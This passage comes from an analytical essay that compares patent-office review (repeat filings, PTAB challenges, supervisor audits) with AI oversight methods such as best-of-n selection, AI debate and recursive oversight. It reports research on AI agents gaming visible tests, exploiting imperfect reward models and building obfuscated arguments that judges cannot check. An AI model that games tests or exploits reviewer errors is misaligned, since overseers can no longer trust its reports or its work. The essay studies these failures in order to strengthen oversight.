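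They tested this with data on 4.7 million applications. For each year from 1991 to 2010, they estimated how well the office's fee income could cover the work waiting for it. They then compared 37 technology groups, ranging from those where applicants often refile, such as software and medical devices, to those where they rarely do, such as furniture. If the office grants patents to avoid repeat filings, the gap in grant rates between high-refiling and low-refiling groups should widen when fee income covers less of the waiting work.

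The gap was flat in the early 1990s, when the office's finances were improving. Between 1994 and 1995, the financial measure fell by about 23 percent and the gap widened by about 11 percentage points. By 2008, when finances were at their worst, the gap had reached 16 points. Patents in the groups that often refile also gained about 1.3 claims relative to the others. The effect was stronger in technologies with more senior examiners, which fits the promotion evidence.

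The 11-point jump in a single year calls for some caution because the patent term changed in 1995. Before the change, applicants often abandoned the original application and carried on with a continuation. Righi and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of patents from continuations had no surviving parent application. That share fell below 20 percent soon after the change. If each abandoned parent counts as a failed application, the drop in abandonments would have raised grant rates most in fields with many continuations, even if examiners had become no more lenient. Frakes and Wasserman report separate checks for changes in patent law, and this explanation fits the extra claims less well. The incentive they describe is real, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

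Frakes and Wasserman also treat RCEs and continuations as serving largely the same purpose. The difference matters because a grant spares the office an RCE but, later evidence suggests, often prompts a continuation. They acknowledge that some applicants will refile even after the office allows every claim.

### The failed limits of 2007 and the fees of 2025

In August 2007 the patent office issued rules that would have allowed an applicant two continuations and one RCE, with more only if the applicant could justify them. A federal court blocked the rules the day before they were to take effect and ruled against the office in 2008. The next year an appeals panel held that the office could make procedural rules of this kind, but that its limit on continuations conflicted with the patent statute. The full court vacated that decision and agreed to rehear the case. The office then withdrew the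 rules, so no court settled whether it can limit repeat filings without Congress.

The office later turned to fees, and since January 19, 2025, it has charged an extra $2,700 for a continuing application filed six years or more after the earliest filing date the application relies on, or $4,000 after nine years, according to National Law Review. The office's stated reason is that a patent that starts late has fewer years left in which its owner might pay maintenance fees, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO's Final Rule on FY 2025 Patent Fees Drops Divisive Proposals* (2024). Applicants file about 80 percent of continuing applications within six years and avoid the surcharge.

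A fee that rises with delay at least targets the right behavior, since late claims are the most likely to follow someone else's product. But Righi and Simcoe estimate that a continuation already costs roughly $6,500, mostly in attorney's fees. An extra $4,000 may discourage a small company that isn't sure its invention is worth anything, but not an applicant who expects royalties from every phone maker. If a standard appears three years after the original filing, the applicant has three more years to target it without paying extra.

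### Five attempts at a 10 percent chance

Suppose an examiner has a 10 percent chance of wrongly granting a bad claim each time the applicant submits it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9^*k*

Two attempts give 19 percent, five give 41 percent and ten give 65 percent.

Repeated attempts also help good claims get granted. If the examiner wrongly rejects a good claim 10 percent of the time, a second attempt lowers the chance of losing it from 10 percent to 1 percent. It also raises the chance of a false grant by 9 points, so the gain and the loss are equal. By the fifth attempt, almost all good claims have already been granted, but the chance of a false grant still rises by more than 6 points. This supports allowing a second attempt and being wary of a fifth.

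Real attempts aren't independent, because the same examiner usually sees the case again with the earlier decisions on file. Some flaws are easy to spot every time, and others lie outside what the examiner knows. Suppose the examiner has a 2 percent chance of missing the flaw on each attempt for nine in ten bad claims, and an 82 percent chance for the rest. The average for a single attempt is still 10 percent, but the chance that a bad claim gets through within five attempts is 19 percent, compared with 41 percent if the attempts were independent. Most of the claims that get through within five attempts do so on the first.

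The chance of a false grant can also rise with each attempt. The applicant learns from a rejection what the examiner noticed, and the examiner may tire of the case. If the chance rises from 10 percent to 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent over five attempts, the chance of at least one false grant is 68 percent. In Righi and colleagues' data, 27 percent of continuing applications went to a new examiner, who may not share the first one's doubts.

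The calculation also assumes that the claim stays the same. Applicants usually narrow a rejected claim, so a claim that deserved rejection in the first round may deserve a patent in the third. In that case the system has worked as intended. Counting attempts doesn't show whether an applicant fixed the problem or only reworded the claim, so someone has to compare the versions.

### AI systems that try again

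An AI agent that writes software can revise and resubmit its work until an AI reviewer accepts it. The reviewer may be a fresh copy of a model, with no memory of the last rejection. To the extent that the reviewer's errors are random, these attempts are closer to independent than a patent applicant's. The false-acceptance rates in *OSReward* are 20 percent for shorter tasks and 37 percent for longer ones. At those rates, three independent attempts would get a failed task accepted 49 percent of the time if it was short and 75 percent if it was long. Polling several copies of the reviewer would remove some of the random errors, but not the errors that the copies share.

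Developers also make many attempts at once. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes *n* answers and a second model scores them. The developer keeps the answer with the highest score. Researchers measure how far this moves the output away from the model's ordinary behavior with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If no two answers get the same score, it equals

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

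To see why, let *u* be the share of ordinary answers that a given answer outscores. Ordinary answers have *u* spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the density of *u* for the best of *n* is *n* × *u*^(*n*−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives the formula.

The divergence grows slowly, but rare scoring errors can quickly dominate the results. Suppose one answer in 1,000 wrongly gets the top score.

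| Answers sampled | Divergence | Chance that a misleading answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% |

A flaw that a developer would probably never notice in ordinary use decides most of the outcomes at 1,000 samples.

In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large scoring model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they selected answers with a small scorer, the large one's score rose at first and then fell as *n* grew. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the gain followed

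*d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

where *a* and *b* depend on the scorer. The gain peaks at one value of *d* and disappears at twice that value, which means four times the divergence. If the best result came at 33 samples, for example, the whole gain would be gone at about 67,000. Larger scorers held up better. The "true" score in this experiment came from another model, so it shows what happens when one scorer imitates another imperfectly, not how people would have judged the answers.

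In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang and colleagues proved more generally that using an imperfect scorer to pick the best of *n* outputs can give worse results when *n* is too large. They also proposed a more cautious selection rule that avoids this decline.

### Work fitted to visible tests

A programming agent that can read its tests is more like an applicant with a pending continuation, because it knows what the overseer will check and can write something to match. Also in 2025, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76 percent of the tasks in one version. Hiding the tests reduced this behavior to almost nothing. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, frontier models were poor at spotting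 their own errors, so rereading the programs afterward may not be enough.

The written instructions correspond to the patent description, because they fix what the work is supposed to be before anyone sees the target. A patent examiner can reject a late claim that goes beyond the description, but tests usually can't reject a program that doesn't follow the instructions unless someone wrote a test for that particular shortcut. Programmers also have a legitimate reason to read the tests, as inventors do for refining their claims, because tests often clarify vague instructions. A developer can therefore leave some tests visible and keep others hidden for the final decision. The scores on the hidden tests must also stay hidden, because an agent that sees them after every attempt can gradually fit its work to those tests too.

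### Limits, prices and records

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts. In simulations of the patent system, limits reduced false grants but also kept many inventors with valid claims from applying. Righi and Simcoe add that applicants facing a limit on continuations might instead put many vague claims in the original application. A limit does less harm to an AI developer, since a model can usually produce another good answer. But it works only if the developer can tell which outputs are attempts at the same task. The patent office can link attempts because a continuation has to name its parent application to get the parent's earlier filing date, whereas an agent that starts a new session may leave no such link.

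Without a limit on repeat attempts, each review has to be stricter. To keep the total chance of a false grant at 10 percent over five independent attempts, an examiner must keep the chance on each one to about 2 percent. In the search model, that takes 34 hours of searching per attempt instead of 20.

Higher fees could pay for that extra work. Frakes and Wasserman (2015) suggested that the fee for a repeat filing should cover its full cost. In *Decreasing the Patent Office's incentives to grant invalid patents* (2017), they also proposed limiting repeat applications and giving examiners more time. The Hamilton Project (2023), which published the proposal, describes the fee reform as raising examination fees and abolishing the fee for issuing a patent. That would remove part of the office's financial reason to grant patents. For AI outputs, a developer can instead raise the score that each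 new attempt has to reach.

Late claims need a different remedy, because the examiner may have no reason to reject them. Righi and Simcoe discuss a proposal by the US Federal Trade Commission to protect companies that adopted a technology before the applicant filed the continuation that claims it. Courts can also refuse to enforce a patent if its owner delayed unreasonably.

A record of earlier rejections helps most when the reviewer changes. It should include the earlier version and the reasons for rejecting it, so that the new reviewer can check whether the applicant or model fixed the problem. A bare list of rejections might lead the reviewer to refuse work that is now correct. To reduce that risk, the reviewer could reach a provisional decision before opening the record. With best-of-n sampling, the reviewer usually sees only the best answer's score and cannot tell whether it came from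 one attempt or the luckiest of 1,000. The record should therefore include the number of samples and their scores.

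## Adding an opponent: patent challenges and AI debate

A patent examiner hears only the applicant's side, because the competitors the patent would affect usually get involved only after it is granted. They can then challenge it in federal court or at the Patent Trial and Appeal Board.

Companies sued by a patent's owner often argue in court that the patent is invalid. The board has held trials on granted patents since 2012, under the America Invents Act of 2011. Most are *inter partes reviews*, in which the challenger can argue only that a claim is not new or is obvious, given earlier patents and publications. A *post-grant review* allows broader objections, but the challenger must file within nine months of the grant.

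### A search without a quota

Challengers pay for their own searches and decide how long to search. A company sued for infringement has a year to request an inter partes review. If millions of dollars depend on the outcome, it can pay specialists to spend months searching foreign journals. The patent's owner pays for the defense, since each side in the United States normally pays its own legal costs. At the board, three administrative patent judges decide the case, normally within a year of accepting it. In court, a judge or jury decides.

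The default rule still favors the patent owner. At the board, the challenger must show that a claim is more likely than not unpatentable, which is the standard the examiner had to meet. In court, the challenger needs clear and convincing evidence.

In the search model with easy and hard flaws, almost all the bad patents that examiners grant after a 20-hour search have hard flaws, which examiners find at a rate of 0.035 per hour. A second examiner with another 20 hours would find half of these flaws, while a challenger with 100 hours would find 97 percent.

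The patent office has some evidence that challengers find prior art that examiners miss. GAO's 2025 audit describes an office study of why the board overturns patents. In most instances, the examiner had not seen the prior art that the challenger used. Examiners had probably missed it because they did not know the emerging technology or its terminology. A rival in the same business knows the terminology, so it searches more effectively than an examiner, as well as for longer.

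Part of this result may come from the rules. The office can turn down a challenge that relies on documents or arguments it has already considered. According to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating IPR Discretionary Denial White Waters with Examiner Error*, good evidence that the examiner made a material error can overcome this and other objections. But challengers are still safer bringing something new, even when the examiner misread an old document. Misreadings may therefore be more common than the study suggests.

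The office now uses these cases to train examiners. Its program had provided more than 4,200 hours of live training by November 2026, and 86 percent of participants said the training helped in their daily work. Nobody has reported whether examiners miss fewer documents after the training.

### Why a third and 40 percent are not error rates

Challengers bring fewer than 1 percent of all patents before the board, according to office data in GAO's audit. Of the patents in proceedings that ended in fiscal 2023, the board wholly or partly invalidated about a third. GAO also cites *Our Divided Patent System*, a 2015 study by Allison, Lemley and Schwartz, which found that about 40 percent of patents litigated in court turn out to be invalid.

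These figures do not measure the share of all patents that are bad, because the challenged patents are not a random sample. The office points out that accused companies often pay for a license when a patent looks strong and fight when it looks weak. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patents are bad, and challengers attack ten patents, of which four are bad. If the board cancels those four, its cancellation rate is 40 percent, eight times the 5 percent of all patents that are bad. We would expect the same 40 percent if 400 of the 1,000 were bad and challengers chose at random.

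Selection also happens after filing, because the parties settle some cases before any decision. A patent office official told GAO that the overturn rate should include patents whose challenges the office rejected at the outset, which would lower the rate. A patent that loses some claims may keep the ones its owner cares about. The law can also change after the grant, so a court may cancel a patent that the examiner was right to allow.

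One inventors' group asked GAO how the office could report nearly 95 percent compliance when the board overturned so many patents. Both figures can be accurate because they cover very different sets of patents.

If challengers attack fewer than 1 percent of patents and succeed against a third of those, the board cancels all or part of at most about 3 patents in 1,000. Matcham and Schankerman estimate in a draft that 19 percent of granted patents, or 190 in 1,000, contain an invalid claim. The two figures rest on different definitions of invalidity, but even a large adjustment for that would leave most patents with invalid claims uncorrected.

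### What the board accepts now

Since November 16, 2026, a challenge has had to pass two screens. *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB*, by the office's director and general counsel (Squires and Duffy, 2026), explains them to the board's judges. First, the director can refuse a case for reasons unrelated to whether the challenger is right. These include economy, the office's ability to finish reviews on time and the integrity of the patent system, according to a May 2026 decision summarized by USPTO (2026). If the director lets the case through, a panel of judges decides whether there is a "reasonable likelihood" that the challenger would defeat at least one claim, the statutory test quoted by Patently-O (2025). If there is, a new panel holds the trial.

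Using a new panel is a change from the practice before October 2025, when the same three judges accepted a challenge and then decided it, according to Willkie's *PTAB Announces New Institution Policy and Proposes Rule Barring Parallel Challenges* (2026). Squires then took over the decision to accept challenges, partly to remove a perception that the judges were self-interested, though he called that perception unfounded in his November memo.

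Kass (2026) reported in May, in *Squires' Institution Flips Are Increasing Uncertainty At PTAB*, that Squires had accepted 25.9 percent of challenges during his year in charge, compared with 58 to 68 percent in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024. Challengers filed 51 petitions in the first three months of 2026, fewer than the 135 they filed in December 2024 alone.

More recent figures look better for challengers. The office turned away about 60 percent of petitions at the first screen in June 2025 but only 15 percent in September 2026. Squires and Duffy take this as a sign that the parties have adapted to the rules. If companies adapted by not filing petitions that were likely to be turned away, the lower refusal rate does not mean that more patents now face a trial.

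Acceptance does not guarantee a decision either. Kass counts 24 reviews that Squires first accepted and later refused. In most of them, Squires relied on a precedent against reading a patent's claims one way at the board and another way in court.

A proposed rule to restrict parallel challenges has been pending since October 2025. It was still not final a year later, McDermott reported in *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes* (2026). A White House agency has held dozens of meetings with supporters and opponents, according to Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands*.

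Supporters of limits object to duplication. C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group that favors limits, cites office figures showing that more than 80 percent of inter partes reviews run alongside a lawsuit in which the same challenger disputes validity. It also reports that 54 percent of petitions are one of several against the same patent. An owner's win against one challenger doesn't bind the next, and every new challenge gives the board another chance to cancel a good patent by mistake.

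### Why perfect courts would not be enough

Schankerman and Schuett asked whether courts could clean up after a weak patent office, and gave the courts every advantage. In the basic version of their model, a court never makes a mistake. Even then, in the 2021 draft, most bad patents survive, because nobody brings a challenge unless it pays. (A bad patent here is one on an invention that its owner would have developed anyway.)

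Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A license costs a competitor $3 million and a lawsuit costs $1 million. The court is always right, so suing pays only if the chance that the patent is bad exceeds one in three. Out of 100 such patents, 44 are bad, so if all 100 owners demand $3 million, it pays to sue.

The owners of bad patents expect this, and some of them offer cheap terms to avoid a lawsuit. Once 16 of the 44 have done so, 28 of the 84 patents whose owners still demand the full price are bad. That is exactly one in three, so a competitor no longer gains by suing. In the model, competitors then sue just often enough to stop more owners of bad patents from demanding the full price.

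Licensing a patent to a competitor on cheap terms doesn't help the competitor's customers. The patent owner can keep prices high by charging a large royalty on each item sold, and compensate the competitor with an upfront payment. Both companies profit from the higher prices, so neither has a reason to go to court over the patent.

Schankerman and Schuett fitted the draft's estimates to US data. In their estimates, 60 of every 100 applications are bad and examiners catch 48 percent of those, so about 31 bad patents are granted along with 40 good ones. Only 17 percent of the bad patents are worth a lawsuit, and the owners of about two-thirds of those avoid one by offering cheap terms. As a result, roughly 6 in every 100 bad patents could reach the perfect court.

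The private reward for suing also differs from the public benefit. A successful challenger frees everyone else from the patent but pays the whole legal bill, so some useful challenges never happen. Other challenges are wasteful, because much of what the winner gains is money that the owner loses. In the simulations, lawsuits cost far more than the harm they remove, but the cheaper trials at the board raise total welfare by 0.8 percent.

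Better examination has a larger effect. In the simulations, the best policy catches 82 percent of bad applications instead of 48, which raises the share of patents that are good from 56 to 83 percent and welfare by 3 percent. It also requires fees about five times as high, which discourage 7 percent of the good inventions. Doubling the resources for each examination would achieve about half the gain. Better examination also makes lawsuits rarer, because a competitor has more reason to believe that a granted patent is good.

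The percentages depend on the model, but the basic argument holds as long as lawsuits are costly and the parties can settle. It is a serious objection to relying on the courts to catch the few errors that matter, because the patent office cannot assume that an opponent will turn up.

### Two AI systems and a judge

In AI debate, the opponent is part of the procedure. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the simplest version:

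1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards each system for winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the answer from step 2, because a system that loses debates when its answer is false should learn to give true answers. A model trained to predict people's verdicts, as in RLHF, can judge most training debates to save human time.

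The case for adding an opponent depends on one assumption, which Irving and colleagues state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as a claim to test in each setting.

They also proved a theorem about what a limited judge can decide if both sides play perfectly. The judge is a computer program *H* that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the question *q*. Alone, it can answer only questions in the class P. If one adviser can hand it a solution *x* to check, it can handle the class NP. With one adviser and one critic, it can settle questions of the form

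∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

This means there is some argument *x* that the judge still accepts after every possible reply *y*. Each further round extends this condition with another argument or reply. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, the judge can decide anything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes.

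Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can test a single number but doesn't have time to test a million. So Alice has to give a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two add up to her total. At least one count must be wrong, so Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge tests it. Doubling the range adds one more split.

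The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes mistakes. It also requires evidence that a debater can't fake. Irving and colleagues note that two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin.

### One obvious claim and one passage

Patents fit the formula well. A claim is obvious if some combination of earlier documents makes it so, whatever the applicant says in reply. The challenger's combination is *x* and the applicant's reply is *y*.

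In the self-lighting umbrella example, the original claim involves 40 documents and 780 possible pairs of them. Alice argues that the claim is obvious and Bob argues that it isn't.

Alice opens by naming one pair, the umbrella with a push-button lamp and the camping lantern that lights up when its frame unfolds. The judge can ignore the other 38 documents. Bob accepts that the old umbrella has a canopy, a shaft and a lamp in its handle, and that the lantern lights up by itself. He objects that nobody would have had a reason to combine them, because the lantern's switch sits against its frame, while an umbrella's lamp is at the far end of the shaft.

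Alice answers with a passage from the lantern's patent, in which a cord can connect the switch to a frame some distance away, "as in a tent or parasol". Bob replies that the user pulls this cord by hand, so opening the frame doesn't switch on anything. The dispute is now only about whether the cord tightens by itself, which the judge can check by reading ten lines.

The judge relies heavily on what Bob did not dispute. If the old umbrella had lacked a lamp, Bob would have won by pointing this out, so his silence is good evidence that it had one. That inference works only if Bob is competent and wants to win. If Alice picks the wrong pair and misses one that would have defeated the claim, she loses even though the claim is obvious. In the original version of debate, switching to a new argument counts as admitting defeat, whereas patent challengers can often file a second petition.

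The passage may not settle everything, because if the cord does tighten by itself, the judge still has to decide whether a mention of parasols gives a skilled person enough reason to combine the two inventions. The debate has narrowed the question a lot, but the judge still needs to know what counts as obvious.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

Irving and colleagues tested only a toy version of debate, in which two systems argued about a handwritten digit by revealing one pixel at a time to a classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four.

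Later experiments used quotations from a text instead of pixels. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people judge answers to questions about stories they had not read. Two human experts who had the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations from it. The study compared this with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert, whose assigned answer is right half the time. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

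In 2024, Khan and colleagues used AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges answered 88 percent correctly, compared with 60 percent without help, and weaker AI judges answered 76 percent correctly, compared with 48 percent. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judges couldn't see, but on other tasks that comparison gave mixed results.

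*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment on consultancy in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate. It also mentions researchers who object to consultancy as a benchmark. Their objection is reasonable, since few people would knowingly rely on an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. But a patent applicant is roughly this kind of adviser, arguing for a grant whether or not the claim deserves one, and the examiner's main protection is their own search.

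Two newer experiments recorded judges' accuracy before and after the arguments.

| Experiment | Judges | Format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, 2025 | People | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, 2025 | People | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| October 2026 | People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| October 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

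The first, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also recorded judges' prior beliefs. Consultancy most reduced the accuracy of judges with mainstream views when the consultant disagreed with them, from 65.5 to 52.6 percent. Consultancy also tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right.

The second is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Its human judges improved by 16 points but still got more than four in ten judgments wrong. The paper says the benefit carries over to related topics, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, has a p-value of 1.0 and so is no evidence that it does. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could also be due to chance (p = 0.068), while the gain for GPT-5.2 just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.044).

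AI judges matter because a developer who wants to train on millions of debates can't have a person judge each one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested this use by having a weaker model score a stronger model's answers after a debate, after a consultancy or from the answer alone, and found that debate helped. The paper also summarizes a 2025 study of weaker systems overseeing stronger ones in four games. For a given gap in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games oversight worked less well as the overseen system got stronger.

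### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob can expose Alice's false count of primes only because he knows which half is wrong. A December 2020 post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, describes a harder case, in which a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find with reasonable effort.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but finding its factors could take longer than anyone can wait. Alice splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that each range contains no factor, which she can do without knowing where the factor is. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but not which. If he picks the wrong range, he ends up attacking a true claim and loses. His chance of guessing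 right through 20 splits is about one in a million, and this number would need around a thousand splits.

The same thing can happen in a patent case. Suppose the applicant gives a separate reason why each of the 780 pairs fails to make the claim obvious. An experienced challenger may be sure that at least one reason is wrong, but checking them all would take months. The examiners in Lei and Wright's study may have been in a similar position when they searched harder on the weaker applications but still granted them.

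Theorists first worked on reducing the amount of computation the honest side needs. The 2018 theorem allowed it to do an exponential amount of work, which no real system could. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced versions of debate in which the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. It also extended the method to AI systems that behave partly at random. This makes honest debate feasible when the honest side can carry out the reasoning step by step, but it doesn't help Bob find the factor.

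The same three researchers addressed that problem in 2025, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the *prover*, still breaks her argument into smaller statements. Bob, the *estimator*, now gives each statement a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a statement and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

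In the factoring example, Bob can say that each of the two ranges has a 50 percent chance of containing the factor. These add up to 100 percent, which is consistent with his claim that the number isn't prime. To beat him, Alice would have to say which range is more likely to contain the factor, and she can't do that any better than he can.

A drawback of the method is that small doubts can also defeat a sound argument. Suppose Alice has a correct proof with 1,000 independent steps, and Bob gives each one a 99.9 percent chance of being true. By his estimates, the chance that all of them hold is only 37 percent. The 2025 guarantee therefore applies only to *stable* arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in the probabilities. An honest prover has to find such an argument, and some true statements may not have one.

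In patent law, an examiner or challenger who is 90 percent sure that one of 780 pairs defeats the claim still has to name the pair. This requirement is reasonable because an applicant can't answer a probability, but it favors applicants with complicated cases. An AI developer is freer to treat a well-supported doubt as a reason to withhold approval or order a longer review.

### What patents cannot tell us about the judge

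The patent record is good evidence that a motivated opponent finds things an overseer misses, especially if the opponent knows the field and has no quota. It also shows the risk of letting opponents choose their cases. AI developers should therefore assign an opponent to every important output, or to a random sample of outputs, rather than wait for a user to complain.

Debate also rules out the kind of deal that protects bad patents. A patent owner and a competitor can both profit from leaving a bad patent alone, but in debate one side can gain only if the other loses. A developer would weaken this protection by also rewarding the two systems for something they can achieve together, such as agreeing quickly. Debaters are also better matched than the parties to a patent dispute, since both can be copies of the same model, while a small patent owner may run out of money fighting a large challenger.

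We learn much less about the judge. A patent case at the board gets three specialists and about a year, while a person who rates AI outputs may have minutes. The prime-counting judge only has to do some addition and test one number, but a judge of an ordinary argument can misunderstand any step. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which studies exchanges with a single AI system, includes in its guarantees how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. If a judge misreads 5 percent of exchanges and any one misreading leads to the wrong verdict, the verdict will be wrong in 23 percent of debates with five exchanges and 64 percent of debates with 20. Narrowing the dispute in more steps therefore doesn't always make a debate easier to judge.

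Patent examiners have little time to judge each application, and the closest evidence on whether an opponent would help them is discouraging. Cotropia and colleagues found that examiners made little use even of documents that a European search report had marked as damaging. But no opponent explained to the examiners why those documents mattered. The patent office could test the effect of an opponent by paying a second searcher to argue against a random sample of applications before the examiner decides, while keeping the examiner's hours the same.

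## Layers of review: patent office supervision and recursive oversight

Most patents are never challenged, so the patent office relies mainly on its own staff to catch examiners' mistakes. Senior examiners check junior examiners' work, supervisors sample the work of both, and a separate quality office audits a sample from the whole agency. Recursive oversight uses a similar chain of AI systems, each helping to check a stronger one. In both cases, the hope is that a few trustworthy people can vouch for far more work than they could read.

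### The chain at the patent office

A junior examiner searches the prior art and drafts the office action, but a primary examiner has to approve it before it goes out. Primary examiners have completed a program that gives them signing authority, and they also sign their own work. The later checks described in GAO's 2025 audit cover much less of this work.

| Who checks | What they check | How much |
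|---|---|---|
| Primary examiner | Junior examiners' office actions, before they go out | All of them |
| Supervisor | Some of each examiner's office actions | At least 8 per examiner a year, about 6% |
| Quality office | A random sample from the whole agency | About 12,000 a year, about 1% |
| Quality office managers | Audits that the director chooses to reopen | 41 changed outcomes from October 2020 to May 2024 |

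Twelve thousand random audits are enough to measure how often the agency as a whole complies with the law. If auditors find that 84 percent of decisions comply, the sampling error is less than one percentage point either way. But twelve thousand audits come to only 1.3 per examiner, far too few to judge any individual. Supervisors have to judge individual examiners, and their reviews count toward examiners' performance ratings.

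### Failing every review and passing

Supervisors look for "clear errors", meaning decisions that no examiner could reasonably have made under the circumstances. For examiners at grade 12 and above, the office then calculates an error rate. It divides the number of reviews that found a clear error by all the office actions the examiner issued that year, including those nobody reviewed. The average examiner issues about 140. One who made a clear error in all eight required reviews would therefore have an error rate of

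8 / 140 = 5.7%

The limit for a "fully successful" rating is 6.49 percent, so this examiner passes. An examiner with nine errors in nine reviews would also pass, at 6.43 percent. An examiner needs ten errors to fail. Fewer than 20 percent of examiners had ten or more reviews in any year from fiscal 2021 to 2023, so most examiners with an average output could not have failed, whatever their supervisors found.

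The formula treats every unreviewed office action as correct. Dividing by the eight reviewed actions would avoid this assumption, but eight reviews are too few to test an examiner against a limit of 6.49 percent. A single error would put the examiner at 12.5 percent. An examiner who makes clear errors in 5 percent of office actions would fail about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34 percent), and one who makes them in 16 percent would pass a quarter of the time (0.84⁸ = 25 percent).

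The office doubled the minimum number of in-depth reviews in fiscal 2026. If that means 16 a year, and the formula and limit haven't changed, an average examiner could still pass with clear errors in nine of those reviews.

The reviewed work may not be typical either. Supervisors can review any finished office action, however they come across it. One examiner told GAO that their supervisor let them choose which office actions to submit, so the examiner took extra care with those. The patent office offers tools for random selection, and some technology centers expect supervisors to use them, but no agency-wide rule requires it.

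Supervisors can also leave an error out of the rating. Officials with experience of these reviews told GAO that they usually coach an examiner the first time or two and charge an error only if the examiner repeats it. An office action with five clear errors counts the same as an office action with one.

Suppose an examiner makes clear errors in 16 percent of office actions. A supervisor who reviews eight at random would find 1.3 errors on average. If the supervisor coaches the examiner on half of those errors and formally charges the rest, the official error rate would be about 0.5 percent. In fiscal 2023, about 84 percent of examiners received a quality rating of "commendable" or "outstanding", and Commerce Department guidance describes "outstanding" performance as rare.

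### Rechecking only the bad news

The quality office picks its cases at random, which avoids the selection problem. But a 2025 audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that the quality office checks its auditors' work unevenly. If an auditor finds that an examiner broke a patentability requirement, at least three other people review the finding, and several more may do so if the examiner's technology center disputes it. The case usually ends there if the auditor finds nothing wrong, which was the result in about 82 percent of findings from fiscal 2021 to 2023. No written policy required supervisors to recheck those findings, and the quality office could not show that anyone had.

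Rechecking only the decisions that auditors faulted raises the reported compliance rate, even if every correction is right. Suppose 200 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and the auditors miss 40 of these but also fault 40 good decisions. Their mistakes cancel out, so they report the correct rate of 80 percent. Managers then recheck the 200 faulted decisions and correctly clear the 40 good ones. The reported rate rises to 84 percent because the 40 missed errors still count as compliant. Once managers have cleared every wrongly faulted decision, the reported rate is too high unless the auditors missed no errors.

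The audits that managers reopened show this pattern. Of the 41 with changed outcomes, 39 went from noncompliant to compliant. Once the quality office has shared an audit with a technology center, its policy allows it to withdraw a criticism but generally not to add one. Technology centers have little reason to report an error the auditor missed, since that would lower their own scores. The formal record contained no explanation for 30 of the 41 changes.

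The office completed roughly 44,000 audits in that period, so the reversals raised the compliance rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Errors that nobody looked for could have a much larger effect. If auditors were wrong about 5 percent of the decisions they cleared, that alone would make the true compliance rate about 4 points lower.

The office's rule for identifying unusually lenient auditors could never identify anyone, because it required a rate of noncompliant findings more than three standard deviations below the average, which worked out to less than zero. The inspector general's office found that 8 of the 62 auditors had significantly lower rates than their colleagues in at least two of three years, and that the office had not audited the work of any of the eight. One of them found obviousness errors in 3 of 231 decisions, when the average rate of 11 percent would have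 produced about 25. Auditors specialize by technology, which may explain some of the gap, but chance almost certainly doesn't explain the rest.

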